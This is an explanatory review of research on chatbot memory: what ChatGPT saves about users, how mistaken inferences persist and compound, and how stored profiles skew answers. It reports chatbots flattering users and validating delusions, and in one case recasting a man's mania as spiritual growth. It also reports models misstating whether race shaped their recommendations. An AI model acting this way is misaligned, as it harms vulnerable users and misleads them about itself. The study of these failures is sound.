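Receipts and photos record what people did but seldom why. A model that infers motives from these records will often be wrong, no matter how many it has.

An account of a user can also move between products. Google's *Make the switch* describes a tool that prompts another chatbot to summarise the user's preferences, so that the user can paste the summary into Gemini. Claude has a similar feature. The student could read the summary before pasting it, but if it included the other chatbot's guess that the student was burned out, Gemini would receive that guess as though the student had stated it.

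### What ChatGPT saved about real users

The best evidence on what a chatbot remembers comes from the study by Dash and colleagues. Their 80 volunteers, mostly from the United States and Europe, used a right in European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, which included every note the model had saved. The model had saved 2,050 notes for 65 of the volunteers. In the conversations that produced these notes, it saved one for roughly every 11 messages.

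No request was detected for 96 percent of the notes, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of a system that relied on strong cues. However, OpenAI's documentation did say that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

GPT-4o classified 28 percent of the notes as containing personal data, as European law defines it, and 7 percent as containing data in specially protected categories, such as health. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT wouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asked. The percentages are only approximate, since the researchers agreed with 74 percent of the personal-data labels they checked.

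Dash and colleagues found psychological content in 52 percent of the notes, but this content is less intimate than it sounds because they count any mention of a person's mental states, including preferences. Of the psychological notes, 73 percent recorded a desire or preference, while 14 percent, or about 7 percent of all notes, included emotions. One of the notes with emotions describes a user who sometimes feels lonely despite having friends and family, and wants more companionship.

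ChatGPT thus saved far more about what people wanted than about how they felt. This fits OpenAI's policy of keeping information that will stay useful. It also means that the notes covered people's hopes for the future, as part of a life story, better than how they were doing at the time.

### "User likes Nirvana"

One volunteer wrote, "Give me bands like Nirvana." ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana."

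This is probably true, since people who want more bands like Nirvana usually like Nirvana. But the user might have been making a playlist for a friend or looking for a support act. Dash and colleagues point out that the note relies on an assumption. GPT-4o, which they also used to judge how well the chats supported each note, rated it "weakly supported". That seems a little harsh, since the user's words make the note likely enough to be a reasonable inference.

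The note leaves out the request it came from. Anyone who reads "Give me bands like Nirvana" can judge how strongly it suggests that the user likes Nirvana. A model that later receives only "User likes Nirvana" can't tell whether the user said so or a model inferred it. A wrong guess about a band will do little harm, but a guess about the student's health or parents can also be saved without the request behind it.

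### How well do the chats support the notes?

Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". This suggests that the users had said 84 percent of these things, but the figure measures something else. For each note, the team calculated

overlap = words in the note that also appear in the user's text / all words in the note

and 84 percent is the average. A note can score highly without any support. Compared with "Give me bands like Nirvana", the note "User likes Nirvana" scores one out of three, because only "Nirvana" matches exactly. If the user had written "my sister likes cheese" in some other chat, the score would rise to two out of three. The full comparison text also includes earlier notes, and since many of those begin with "User", the score could easily reach 100 percent. "User hates Nirvana" would do equally well if the user had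 ever written that somebody hates something.

The result depends heavily on how much text the researchers include. They also had GPT-4o rate the support for each note from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated).

| Text compared with the note | Average word overlap | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47% | 3.4 |
| All the user's messages so far in that conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
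| The same, plus earlier notes from that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| The user's full history, including notes from past conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

Some of the increase is legitimate, because a note may combine remarks from the start and end of a conversation, which makes the last message alone too strict a test. But adding earlier notes from the same conversation raised the overlap by seven percentage points without changing the average rating, so the extra matching words apparently provided no extra support.

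The ratings are better evidence than the overlap. With the full history, GPT-4o rated 77 percent of the notes as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 ratings and agreed with nearly all of them.

So most notes were faithful to what people had typed. The 9 percent with weak or no support come to about 185 notes, or nearly three for each person who had any. Some of these aren't errors, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. For example, it rated a note of one user's name as unsupported, though the name was probably in an attached CV. Some notes with good ratings could also be wrong, because the full history includes previous notes, and a mistaken note could count as support for a later one.

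Even three poorly supported notes can matter, because a life story can depend on very few details. If the memory held 30 accurate notes about the student's coursework, food and films, plus the note "burned out after a strict upbringing", any account of the student's life would be based mostly on that last note.

### Do passing symptoms become lasting traits?

In September 2026, Zaman and Hoque published a similar audit that focused on health. They examined the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in four countries and found 7,051 notes belonging to 766 of them. Over 95 percent of the notes were saved automatically. The researchers conclude that memory "selectively condenses temporary, symptom-level disclosures into permanent diagnostic traits".

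Their examples make this plausible. One note records that the user has "a persistent dry cough", a slight fever in the evenings and some breathlessness when walking. It is undated and in the present tense, so it would read the same a year later, when the cough had presumably gone. However, Zaman and Hoque had a language model replace identifying details in the examples to protect the volunteers, and they don't print the messages that led to the notes, so readers can't check whether "persistent" was the user's word or ChatGPT's.

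ChatGPT seems to have been relatively good at leaving symptoms out of its memory. Descriptions of symptoms made up 16 percent of the health disclosures in the chats but only 4.3 percent of those in memory. ChatGPT saved one note about symptoms for every 49 conversations about them, compared with about one for every eight conversations that included details such as age or occupation in a medical context.

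ChatGPT may have saved few symptoms but recorded those few as if they would last. Some symptoms may also be missing from the count because ChatGPT rewrote them as diagnoses, as the researchers suspect. Their seven categories have no clear place for an ordinary diagnosis such as asthma, so the totals can't show whether this happened. A proper test would compare each health note with the conversation it came from and check whether the note made the problem sound more certain or more permanent. Zaman and Hoque had the data to do this, because every note in their dataset is linked to a conversation.

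Their headline figure for health in memory is also doubtful. A language model labelled 41 percent of the notes as health disclosures but gave 82 percent of the notes the lowest risk score, which the researchers define as containing no personal health data. At least 1,608 notes must therefore have received both the label and the lowest score. Most of the supposed disclosures were details like age and occupation. Counting only the notes with a higher risk score lowers the figure to 18 percent.

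### Lost dates and qualifiers

Shortening a conversation to one sentence always loses something, and the words that limit a claim, such as "lately", "I think" or "my sister says", may be lost first. *MemGuard* (2026), a paper on errors in chatbot memory, gives an example in which a remark about how the user has been "lately" becomes "User has anxiety disorder." The example was invented for a set of instructions on classifying errors, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A summary can also keep such words, as the note about the lonely volunteer did with "at times".

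*HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, distinguishes three kinds of mistake that a single score for the final answer would combine. A system may record a fact wrongly when it first extracts it, for example by noting that someone who likes parrots dislikes them. It may also fail to update the record after a change, or answer a later question incorrectly even though the record is right.

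Dreaming addresses part of the problem. In OpenAI's example, a memory of an upcoming trip becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This works well for events with a date, but the system has no date for when a cough clears up or a student stops dreading a conversation, and users rarely come back to report that they feel fine.

The word "went" in the update is also a guess unless the user has mentioned being in Singapore, because trips get cancelled. Venkatachary describes the same kind of error at Google, where the model often treats a confirmation email as proof that someone attended an event.

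### How an early error can last

Suppose ChatGPT guesses that the student is burned out and saves "User is recovering from burnout". Two months later, the student asks for help finding a job. The model receives the note along with the request and suggests looking for something low-pressure after the burnout. The student likes the suggestion, ignores the remark about burnout, and asks which jobs would suit. The model then saves "User wants low-pressure work because of burnout". Memory now contains two notes that agree, but both come from the same guess.

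Researchers have tested parts of this sequence, nearly always with simulated users. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what happens when an AI assistant proposes something and the user neither accepts nor rejects it. In two assistants with built-in memory, Hermes and OpenJarvis, 86 to 100 percent of the unanswered proposals that stayed in memory appeared there as confirmed information or as facts about the user. These percentages exclude proposals the assistants forgot, so they don't show how often an assistant saves a proposal. The saved entries hardly ever recorded that the idea had come from the assistant.

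One note in Dash and colleagues' study may have arisen this way. A user asked ChatGPT to give someone a more interesting occupation, but not travel writer. In the resulting note, the person is now creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user didn't mention fashion in that message, so ChatGPT probably invented the job.

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) tested whether using memory changes what later goes into it. A language model played users over several sessions, and the system summarised every session into a record. The two conditions differed only in whether the assistant could read this record during the conversation. When it could, its answers were better, but the record also revealed more about the user, and the gap widened with each session. In one example, a user mentions that their work shifts change. The assistant takes this for granted in the next session, and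 the user confirms it and adds a new detail, which also goes into the record.

The same loop reinforced incorrect information. Users who want to correct a false detail about themselves usually have to reveal the true one, and some will prefer to leave the mistake uncorrected. The student might let "burnout" stand as the reason for leaving the course rather than explain that the real reason is money.

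Small additions can build up quickly. *The Personalization Mirage*, a 2026 paper on invented user profiles, reports a pilot test that started with three facts about a simulated user. By the eighth round of conversation, some models, including GPT-5.5, had stored more than 120 inferred attributes. No model withdrew an inference in response to a later message that contradicted it. In round two, GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle", and it kept this after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

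This test covered only two simulated users. The models were also instructed to retain earlier attributes, so some accumulation was bound to happen. The differences between models are more informative, because all of them had the same instructions and some still added almost nothing.

### Do errors fade when memory is rewritten?

Each time a system rewrites its summary, it can drop a mistake or bring back an earlier one. *KEEPER* (2026), which studies AI agents that rewrite a text memory, shows how an incorrect claim can pass from one version to the next alongside valid facts. It distinguishes between errors that persist, errors that return after a correction, and errors that disappear without anyone correcting them.

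Errors that return matter a lot for memory synthesis. Suppose that each rewrite has a 10 percent chance of removing the claim about burnout if it is there, and a 5 percent chance of adding it if it isn't, because the original chat is still in the student's history. In the long run, the claim will be present in

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 1/3

of the versions, however many times the system removes it. This is presumably one reason why OpenAI tells users who want something forgotten to delete the original chat as well as the memory. Corrections can fail at Google too. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who says that they don't usually eat steak and gets a recommendation for a steakhouse a week later.

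Synthesis should arguably make memory more accurate, because a single mistake will stand out among many correct facts. *RGMem* (2025) describes a system that builds a general picture of the user from dominant patterns in the details. In its case study, a language model extracts six facts from a conversation. Five concern a summer trip to London, such as a museum visit and a theatre ticket, but the model invented the sixth, a romantic weekend in Paris. The system bases the user's profile on the five facts about London and leaves Paris out.

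Relying on the majority of several notes can reduce error when the notes' errors are independent. If five notes each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong about the same yes-or-no question, the majority will be wrong about 6 percent of the time. If the last four notes all derive from the first, all five will be right or wrong together, and the chance of error stays at 20 percent.

The case study also involves an error that doesn't fit. A system that looks for dominant patterns would probably keep "strict parents", because it fits very well with a student who has put off telling their parents something for three weeks. The same system might discard a true fact for being unusual, such as the weekend in Paris if the user really had wanted one.

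*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) follows errors through replies, stored memories and the user's next questions. It finds that some errors persist, some decay and some reappear later. The outcome varies with the type of memory system, so a finding about one company's chatbot may not apply to another's.

For real users, the evidence is indirect. Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier notes may influence later ones, because they found more word overlap when they included notes from past conversations. But adding any text creates more opportunities for words to match. To establish the effect, researchers would need to find a false note in someone's account and trace it through later answers into new notes, ideally comparing the account with a copy that lacks the false note.

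That has become harder. Both audits of real accounts cover the older system of saved notes, which is no longer ChatGPT's default, though users can still choose it. To the best of Zaman and Hoque's knowledge, the data users can currently export from ChatGPT doesn't include the new memory entries.

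## How does the model's picture of a user change its answers?

What a chatbot has inferred or saved about a user can change its answers, even to questions about other people. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question about Kevin, who has been in his job for a few years and unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion. The model has to choose what he most likely feels from pride, relief, joy, hope and guilt, and the correct answer is joy.

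| What the model has in memory about the user | Its answer about Kevin |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Joy |
| The user is wealthy and well connected | Pride |
| The user faces economic or social barriers | Relief |

Kevin isn't the user, so the user's wealth isn't evidence of how Kevin feels. The model seems to have answered as though the promotion were happening to the user.

A model's picture of the user can make its answer worse in three ways. The model may rely on a false trait, as when it gives the student who is leaving a course advice about burnout they never had. It may bring up a true trait that is irrelevant, as with Kevin. Or it may use a true trait to flatter the user, for example by telling a student who values independence that keeping the news from their parents was brave. Tests on fairly recent models show the second and third problems directly. The evidence on false traits is mostly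 indirect, because nearly all of these tests give the model a profile and treat it as true.

### From a note to an answer

For a saved note to affect an answer, the model has to receive it, treat it as relevant and use it in the reply. The simplest systems give the model everything. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the resulting prompt as

p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the full set of notes about the user, q is the new question, and ‖ joins the two texts. System prompts that outsiders have extracted suggest that the major chatbots usually work this way. A request for a cake recipe would then arrive together with the note about strict parents, and the model would have to work out for itself that the parents don't matter.

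Other systems search the memory for notes that are close in meaning to the question and pass only those to the model. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that such systems retrieved notes even when the question was unrelated to anything the user had discussed. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Closeness in meaning is also a poor test of relevance. If the student asks how a friend should tell her parents that she is leaving university, the notes about the student's own parents will match the question very well even though they describe a different family.

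Models also treat more facts about a user as relevant than people do. Zhang and colleagues paired facts about real users with new requests and asked three annotators and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether each fact should affect the reply. The models marked 20 to 40 percent more facts as relevant than the annotators did. The models also agreed strongly with one another, so checking one model with another would probably not catch the problem.

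A trait can change the tone of a reply or its substance. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports how far chatbots adapted to a user's personality, on a scale from 1 to 5. Telling the chatbot the trait raised the score by 1.18 points, while leaving it to infer the trait from the conversation raised the score by about 0.47. The chatbots mostly mirrored obvious moods and energy, and rarely adjusted to quieter users. A worried message from the student would therefore probably get a gentle reply, even if the chatbot had inferred nothing about the cause of the worry.

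In one example, Holmov and colleagues changed only the model's internal estimate of a user's income, from middle to low. The travel recommendations shifted towards cheaper options, although the request was the same. This could save time for someone on a tight budget, but someone whose income the model had underestimated would get the same cheap options with no hint of the reason.

### What users gain

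People value answers that fit their circumstances. In a field study of health messages, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), participants found messages from a language model more responsive to their situation than messages from templates. One participant, who was having a bad day, liked getting sympathy along with specific steps to take. Another disliked repeating themselves every day and wished the system had some memory. These comments come from a few participants and don't show whether the advice improved anyone's health.

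Recent models usually use a memory when a question requires it. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 questions that a model could answer well only by using its notes, such as requests that depend on the user's stated preferences. The median model failed on about one in six, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed on only two.

It is harder to show that personalized answers are better. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, human judges preferred the personalized reply to a generic one in about 45 percent of cases and found it no better in the rest. The models didn't have to find relevant facts about the user, because the test supplied them. Language models acting as judges rated the personalized replies much higher than people did, so companies that rely on such judges could easily overestimate how much their users benefit.

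Models can also underuse what they have stored. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), which used synthetic users, reports a gap between remembering health information and acting on it. For example, a chatbot might save a user's nut allergy and still recommend a satay sauce. This mistake could be far more serious than an unwanted mention of a hobby, so a chatbot that ignored its memory by default would not necessarily be safer.

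### Advice that follows an assumed identity

In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues ran an early test of whether advice changes with a user's implied race. They sent about 120,000 synthetic requests to seven models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, for recommendations of universities to apply to or neighbourhoods to live in. Some users stated their race, while others only mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, or wrote in a dialect associated with one. The researchers then used US government data to calculate the average share of people of the user's race in the recommended places.

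When users stated their race, the recommendations changed a lot, which the users may have wanted. Mentioning an organisation or interest associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect. Dialect had little effect on which places the models recommended, but it changed how they described them. When every student raised the same concern about cost, the models emphasised part-time work more for Black students and in-state tuition more for Asian students.

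The researchers also asked each model whether race had influenced its recommendations. When the user had only implied their race, the models answered yes at most 7.7 percent of the time. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not acknowledge any influence, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were 17.1 percent Black on average, compared with 12.5 percent for users who gave no clue to their race. The gap is modest, but a user who asked about it would have got a misleading answer. That answer was not necessarily deceptive, since the model generates its explanation afterwards and may have no access to what caused the recommendation.

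In this experiment, the cue always matched the simulated user's race. A white volunteer at the same organisation would presumably have received the same list, based on a false assumption about their race. With no cues at all, the recommendations were close to those for white users, so leaving cues out wasn't neutral either.

Political views can have a similar effect. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up ChatGPT accounts for two invented Americans, one with typically Republican views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and one with typically Democratic views. Neither persona named a party. When the researchers asked eight questions on other subjects, ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often in its answers to the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often in its answers to the Democratic one. This happened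 whether the views were in ChatGPT's memory or in the user's written instructions.

Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the researchers asked eight questions and used one account for each persona's memory. The memories also contained not just the chosen views but some of the reasons the researchers gave for them. ChatGPT had saved nothing when the researchers repeated their statements ten times, so they discussed each subject with it at length.

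*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because its participants were real users. Thirty-eight students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini then explained ten political topics, with and without a student's conversation history, and the students rated how well each explanation matched their own views. Access to the history made no significant difference by itself, but the match was closer when the model could describe the student's politics accurately. Explanations from a model with a very accurate picture of the student's politics scored roughly a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than those from a model that had inferred nothing.

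The most recent evidence that models adapt to users without saying so comes from Zhong and colleagues, whose tests of confidence showed that models rarely mention recognising a user. They also gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests that might or might not be harmful, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. The model was 7.3 percentage points less likely to be suspicious of Amanda Askell than of ordinary users, and 8.1 points more likely to give her substantive help. It was 14 points more likely to be suspicious of Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising the AI industry, and 13 points less likely to give her substantive help. The rate of outright refusal hardly changed on average for well-known AI figures, so counting only refusals would not have revealed these differences. Ordinary users were the baseline, so the results don't show how much models adapt to the traits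 of people who aren't famous.

Llama-3.3-70B extracted unsupported facts from real chats, and assumed traits changed the answers of several models. Hu and colleagues tested how models respond when users refer to plausible events that aren't in the model's memory. Models with a memory were more likely to go along with these false claims than models without one. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting them fell from 68 out of 100 without a memory to between 22 and 27 with one, depending on the memory system. These results support parts of the argument, but none of the experiments gives a current model a false conclusion about a real person and measures how much worse its advice becomes.

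### True memories in the wrong place

Suppose a user who loves music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, use this case to explain how a chatbot should weigh a memory against a request. In simplified form, their rule is

P(want | request, memory) ∝ P(request | want, memory) × P(want | memory)

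where ∝ means "is proportional to". Say that 80 percent of this user's music requests are for something rhythmic and 20 percent are for something calm. Say also that the user mentions sleep in 1 percent of the rhythmic requests and 30 percent of the calm ones. The probability that they want rhythmic music this time is then 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.06), or about 12 percent. A chatbot that went by memory alone would put it at 80 percent and might recommend drum and bass at bedtime.

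Feng and colleagues gave people and four models a preference and a request, and asked whether the preference should determine the answer, contribute to it or play no part. The instructions explicitly told the models to judge whether each preference applied. When the preference was irrelevant, people recognised this 86 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 6 to 38 percent, with GPT-5 at 12 percent. When there were three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people dismissed all of them in 75 percent of cases, and GPT-5 never did.

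The researchers' results give mixed support to their conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The smallest of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst with a single irrelevant preference but best with several, ignoring all of them in 12 percent of cases.

Hu and colleagues scored chatbots' replies out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references when questions were unrelated to the user's interests. GPT-4o mini without a memory scored almost 100 because it had nothing personal to refer to. It scored 78 with a system that looked up old messages, and between 38 and 48 with three systems that process messages into more structured memories. If this holds for commercial chatbots, turning a set of notes into something closer to a life story may also make the chatbot more likely to bring the story up. However, most of the models in this test were small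 or old.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 newer models. They wrote 200 cases in which a memory from one part of life could intrude on a question about another, and 200 in which the user's stored beliefs could bias an answer that ought to be objective. The table gives failure rates for three of the models, along with the rates for questions that needed a memory.

| Model | Uses an irrelevant memory | Defers to the user's beliefs | Fails to use a needed memory |
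|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates overstate how often the problem would occur in ordinary use. The researchers used a search procedure to find cases that made models fail. In the first two columns, they also generated three replies to each question and counted a failure if any one of them was bad. If every reply had the same chance f of being bad, the chance of at least one bad reply in three would be

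1 − (1 − f)³

A rate of 53 percent would then mean that 22 percent of individual replies were bad. If instead some questions always produced bad replies and the others never did, 53 percent of individual replies would be bad. The true figure for the median model is somewhere between these two, on questions chosen for their difficulty.

The failure rate was highest, at 61 percent, when memories of education and formative experiences intruded on questions about health. This is the kind of link found in a life story. If the student asked about headaches, a chatbot might bring up the unfinished course instead of asking about their eyesight. Another common mistake was to apply the user's traits to other people, as in Kevin's case. When the researchers swapped memories at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the models were responding to particular memories that seemed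 relevant.

Fang and colleagues gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with and without a user profile, after removing nine questions whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background. Adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 91 percent right without a profile, 80 percent with an advantaged user and 77 percent with a disadvantaged one, so the presence of a profile affected its score much more than the kind of user described. DeepSeek-R1 had a larger gap between the two kinds of user, scoring 82 percent with advantaged users and 77 percent with disadvantaged ones. Qwen2.5 7B did better with disadvantaged users.

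Some of the differences also appeared when the researchers rewrote a similar test as requests for advice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose worse advice, as ranked by experts, for women and non-binary users than for men. A small Qwen model favoured women and non-binary users. Such biases evidently vary between models, and the models tested are all old now.

An irrelevant memory can also remove something useful from an answer without leaving any visible trace. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, combined 50 invented users with 100 open-ended requests for advice. For each combination, they worked out which suggestions would be useful to that user and calculated

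recall = useful suggestions in the reply / all useful suggestions

Suppose the student asks what to do after leaving the course, and five options would be useful: a job, an apprenticeship, a transfer, a year off, and a return to the same course later. A chatbot with "burned out" in its memory might suggest only the year off and an easy job, which covers two of the five options, a recall of 0.4. Across 13 models, personal information worsened the scores for this kind of narrowing by an average of 42 percent.

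Newer models don't all respond to memory in the same way. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a test from real users' social media activity, which they had anonymized and extended with synthetic details. They counted a reply as over-personalized if it brought up an interest too often, revealed a sensitive inference, used personal details where none were needed or flattered the user. Giving the models a written memory made GPT-5.5 over-personalize more and Gemini 3.5 Flash less. It is unclear why the effects differed.

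### Memory and flattery

Jain and colleagues also used the students' conversations to test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. They took ten situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all cases where the forum had decided that the person had. Five models then answered as if a student had asked about each one. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

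| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

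A model wrote each memory profile from the student's conversations, so the profile added no facts about the student. Yet for the first three models, the profile increased sycophancy much more than the conversations did. This may be because a short description of someone is easier to use than two weeks of messages about coursework and recipes, or because the prompt with the profile also told the model to personalize its answer. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, though commercial chatbots may well combine a profile with similar instructions.

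Some of the increase in sycophancy did not depend on information about the user. When the researchers replaced the students' conversations with unrelated ones, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. How accurately a model could describe a student's personality made no significant difference to its sycophancy. A chatbot can therefore become more sycophantic with more context, without understanding the user any better.

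PersistBench's figures for deferring to users' beliefs are more direct evidence that the content of the memory causes failures. In these cases, the notes might record a strong opinion, an important part of the user's identity or a claim to expertise, and the user then asked a neutral question. Failures were much rarer when the researchers turned the memory off. By the same calculation as before, between 72 and 98 percent of the median model's individual replies were bad. The failure rate was highest for questions about money, at 99 percent, and lowest for questions about health, at 89 percent.

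GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in the tests by Jain and colleagues, but its successor, GPT-5.2, failed 59 percent of the PersistBench cases. The two results are compatible. The students' profiles came from everyday use and may have contained little relevant to the ten situations, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues chose memories likely to make a model agree with the user. An ordinary profile may do little harm in most conversations but still distort the answer when a user asks about the belief that matters most to them.

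## What can such a story do to a vulnerable person's understanding of themselves?

For many people, the belief that matters most is about who they are. If the student who is leaving a course already half suspects that a strict upbringing burned them out, and a chatbot agrees, the student might start to remember their childhood differently, explain themselves to friends in the chatbot's words, and plan the next year as a recovery.

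The evidence on these effects comes from psychologists' research on life stories, from chat logs, and from psychiatric cases that are mostly far more extreme than the student's. Many of the logs and reports come from people who say a chatbot harmed them. This material can illustrate how things go wrong, but it can't show how often harm occurs or establish that the chatbot caused it.

### Life stories and their listeners

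In McAdams's theory, people start to build a life story in late adolescence. They pick out some memories, connect them to the person they have become, and leave out many others. A man might say that he became a paediatrician because his sister was ill as a child, and that he finds it hard to trust women because his college girlfriend broke his heart.

McAdams and McLean report that people who find some redemptive meaning in their suffering and whose life stories feature personal agency and exploration tend to have better mental health. This is a correlation, and it could partly be because people who already feel better tell more hopeful stories.

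People rarely compose these stories alone. McAdams and McLean trace narrative identity to childhood conversations. *TOGETHER WE ARE UNBEATABLE*, a study of blogs by young women whose brother or sister had cancer, starts from the theory that tellers and listeners construct personal stories together. *I can't have it; I am a man. A young man!*, a study of men with fibromyalgia, takes a similar view, in which listeners influence what the teller includes and how they tell it. For example, a friend might ask, "Was it really your parents, or was it that awful job?"

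All of this work concerns human listeners. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) extends the idea to chatbots, which it says many people experience as "quasi-others", without taking them to be conscious. It argues that other people can correct misleading or self-serving stories as well as confirm accurate ones, and that lonely people miss out on having their identity confirmed. A chatbot might provide some of that confirmation. But it has only what the student has typed to go on, whereas a friend who has met the student's parents can object to the word "strict".

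*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) calls the chatbot's contribution "affirmative narration". On this account, the chatbot draws on stories in its training data and habits from later training to generate text, which the user reads as a story even though the machine doesn't intend to tell one. The article argues that the same mechanisms operate in everyday chats and in the extreme cases that reach the news.

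### Naming a struggle as a condition

A diagnosis can change how someone sees years of their life. If the student learned that they had ADHD, they might stop blaming their unfinished coursework on laziness and look for treatment. But if they believed they had ADHD when they didn't, they might look for the wrong treatment and overlook the real problem.

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) describes autistic people who use ChatGPT to confirm, explore and express their autistic identity. ChatGPT also helps them plan tasks, calm down when overwhelmed, and translate between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating. The researchers found that it could also reinforce delusional thinking or diminish users' autistic identity.

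Some autistic users feel they have to mention their autism to get relevant advice, while others worry that the model will stigmatise them if they do. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) tests how much a model's advice changes after this disclosure and how far stereotypes explain the change.

A chatbot can be the first to suggest a diagnosis to a user. Suppose it tells the student that putting off difficult conversations is a common sign of ADHD, and the student's next message begins, "As someone with ADHD". The student now seems to be disclosing a diagnosis, but the label came from the chatbot, and there is no more evidence for it than before.

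Chatbots do make confident diagnoses of other people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, other Claude models classified the conversations and summarised the patterns. Claude sometimes risked distorting a user's view of reality by making diagnostic claims, such as that somebody was "clearly a narcissist", but more often by validating what the user already believed.

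A chatbot can also talk someone out of a diagnosis they need. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length to ChatGPT about a spiritual awakening. When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding". When he asked why he was in hospital, it suggested that others could mistake his inner awakening for mania.

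He refused the antipsychotic that doctors prescribed in the emergency department, and said that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he had taken are the more likely cause of the episode, and they call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. ChatGPT also gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it recast his symptoms as growth, which gave him a reason to refuse treatment.

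### Giving it a single cause

"Strict parents" is an attractive explanation for the student because it could account for the choice of course, the burnout, and the three weeks of silence. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations about relationships. After hearing only one side, Claude called users' partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive", and some users ended relationships based on these judgments.

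Sometimes Claude may have been right. Some partners are abusive, and the people they abuse may need to hear it. But Claude can't ask the partner, and an unfair account of a good partner can look much like an accurate report of abuse.

True facts can support a false explanation if the chatbot picks the ones that fit. Suppose the student thinks there is a 20 percent chance that their upbringing is why they are leaving. The chatbot then brings up five true things the student once mentioned, such as an argument over exam results. The student treats each as 1.5 times more likely if the upbringing is to blame. The odds rise from 0.25 to

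0.25 × 1.5⁵ = 1.9

which is a probability of about 65 percent. But if the chatbot was looking for memories that fit, it could have found five in almost any childhood. In that case they are no evidence at all, and the student should still believe that the chance is 20 percent.

Selection of this kind may help to explain a result in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). In its mathematical model, a sycophantic chatbot can lead even an ideally rational user into false beliefs. Forcing the chatbot to stick to facts makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it.

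At the extreme, the story gives one cause for everything that happens to a person. In the worst conversations Sharma and colleagues found, Claude treated technical glitches, social media activity and coincidences of timing as proof of a single conspiracy against the user. Such a story can also discredit the people most likely to question it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which collects cases from the press, includes a mother's report that a chatbot portrayed her son's parents as dangerous and advised him to stop taking his medication.

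### Casting the user as a victim or as chosen

The conspiracy conversations typically ran for 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Users started with a suspicion, asked whether they were crazy, and treated each answer of "CONFIRMED" as further proof. In another group of conversations, users presented themselves as prophets, shamans or gods, and Claude affirmed these claims just as emphatically. Claude seldom or inconsistently recommended professional help to the first group and didn't recommend it to the second.

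Such conversations are rare. Sharma and colleagues rated 0.076 percent of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. They found signs in 0.048 percent of conversations that the user had adopted a distorted belief. They consider this figure a lower bound, because many users who act on a false belief never return to the conversation to report it.

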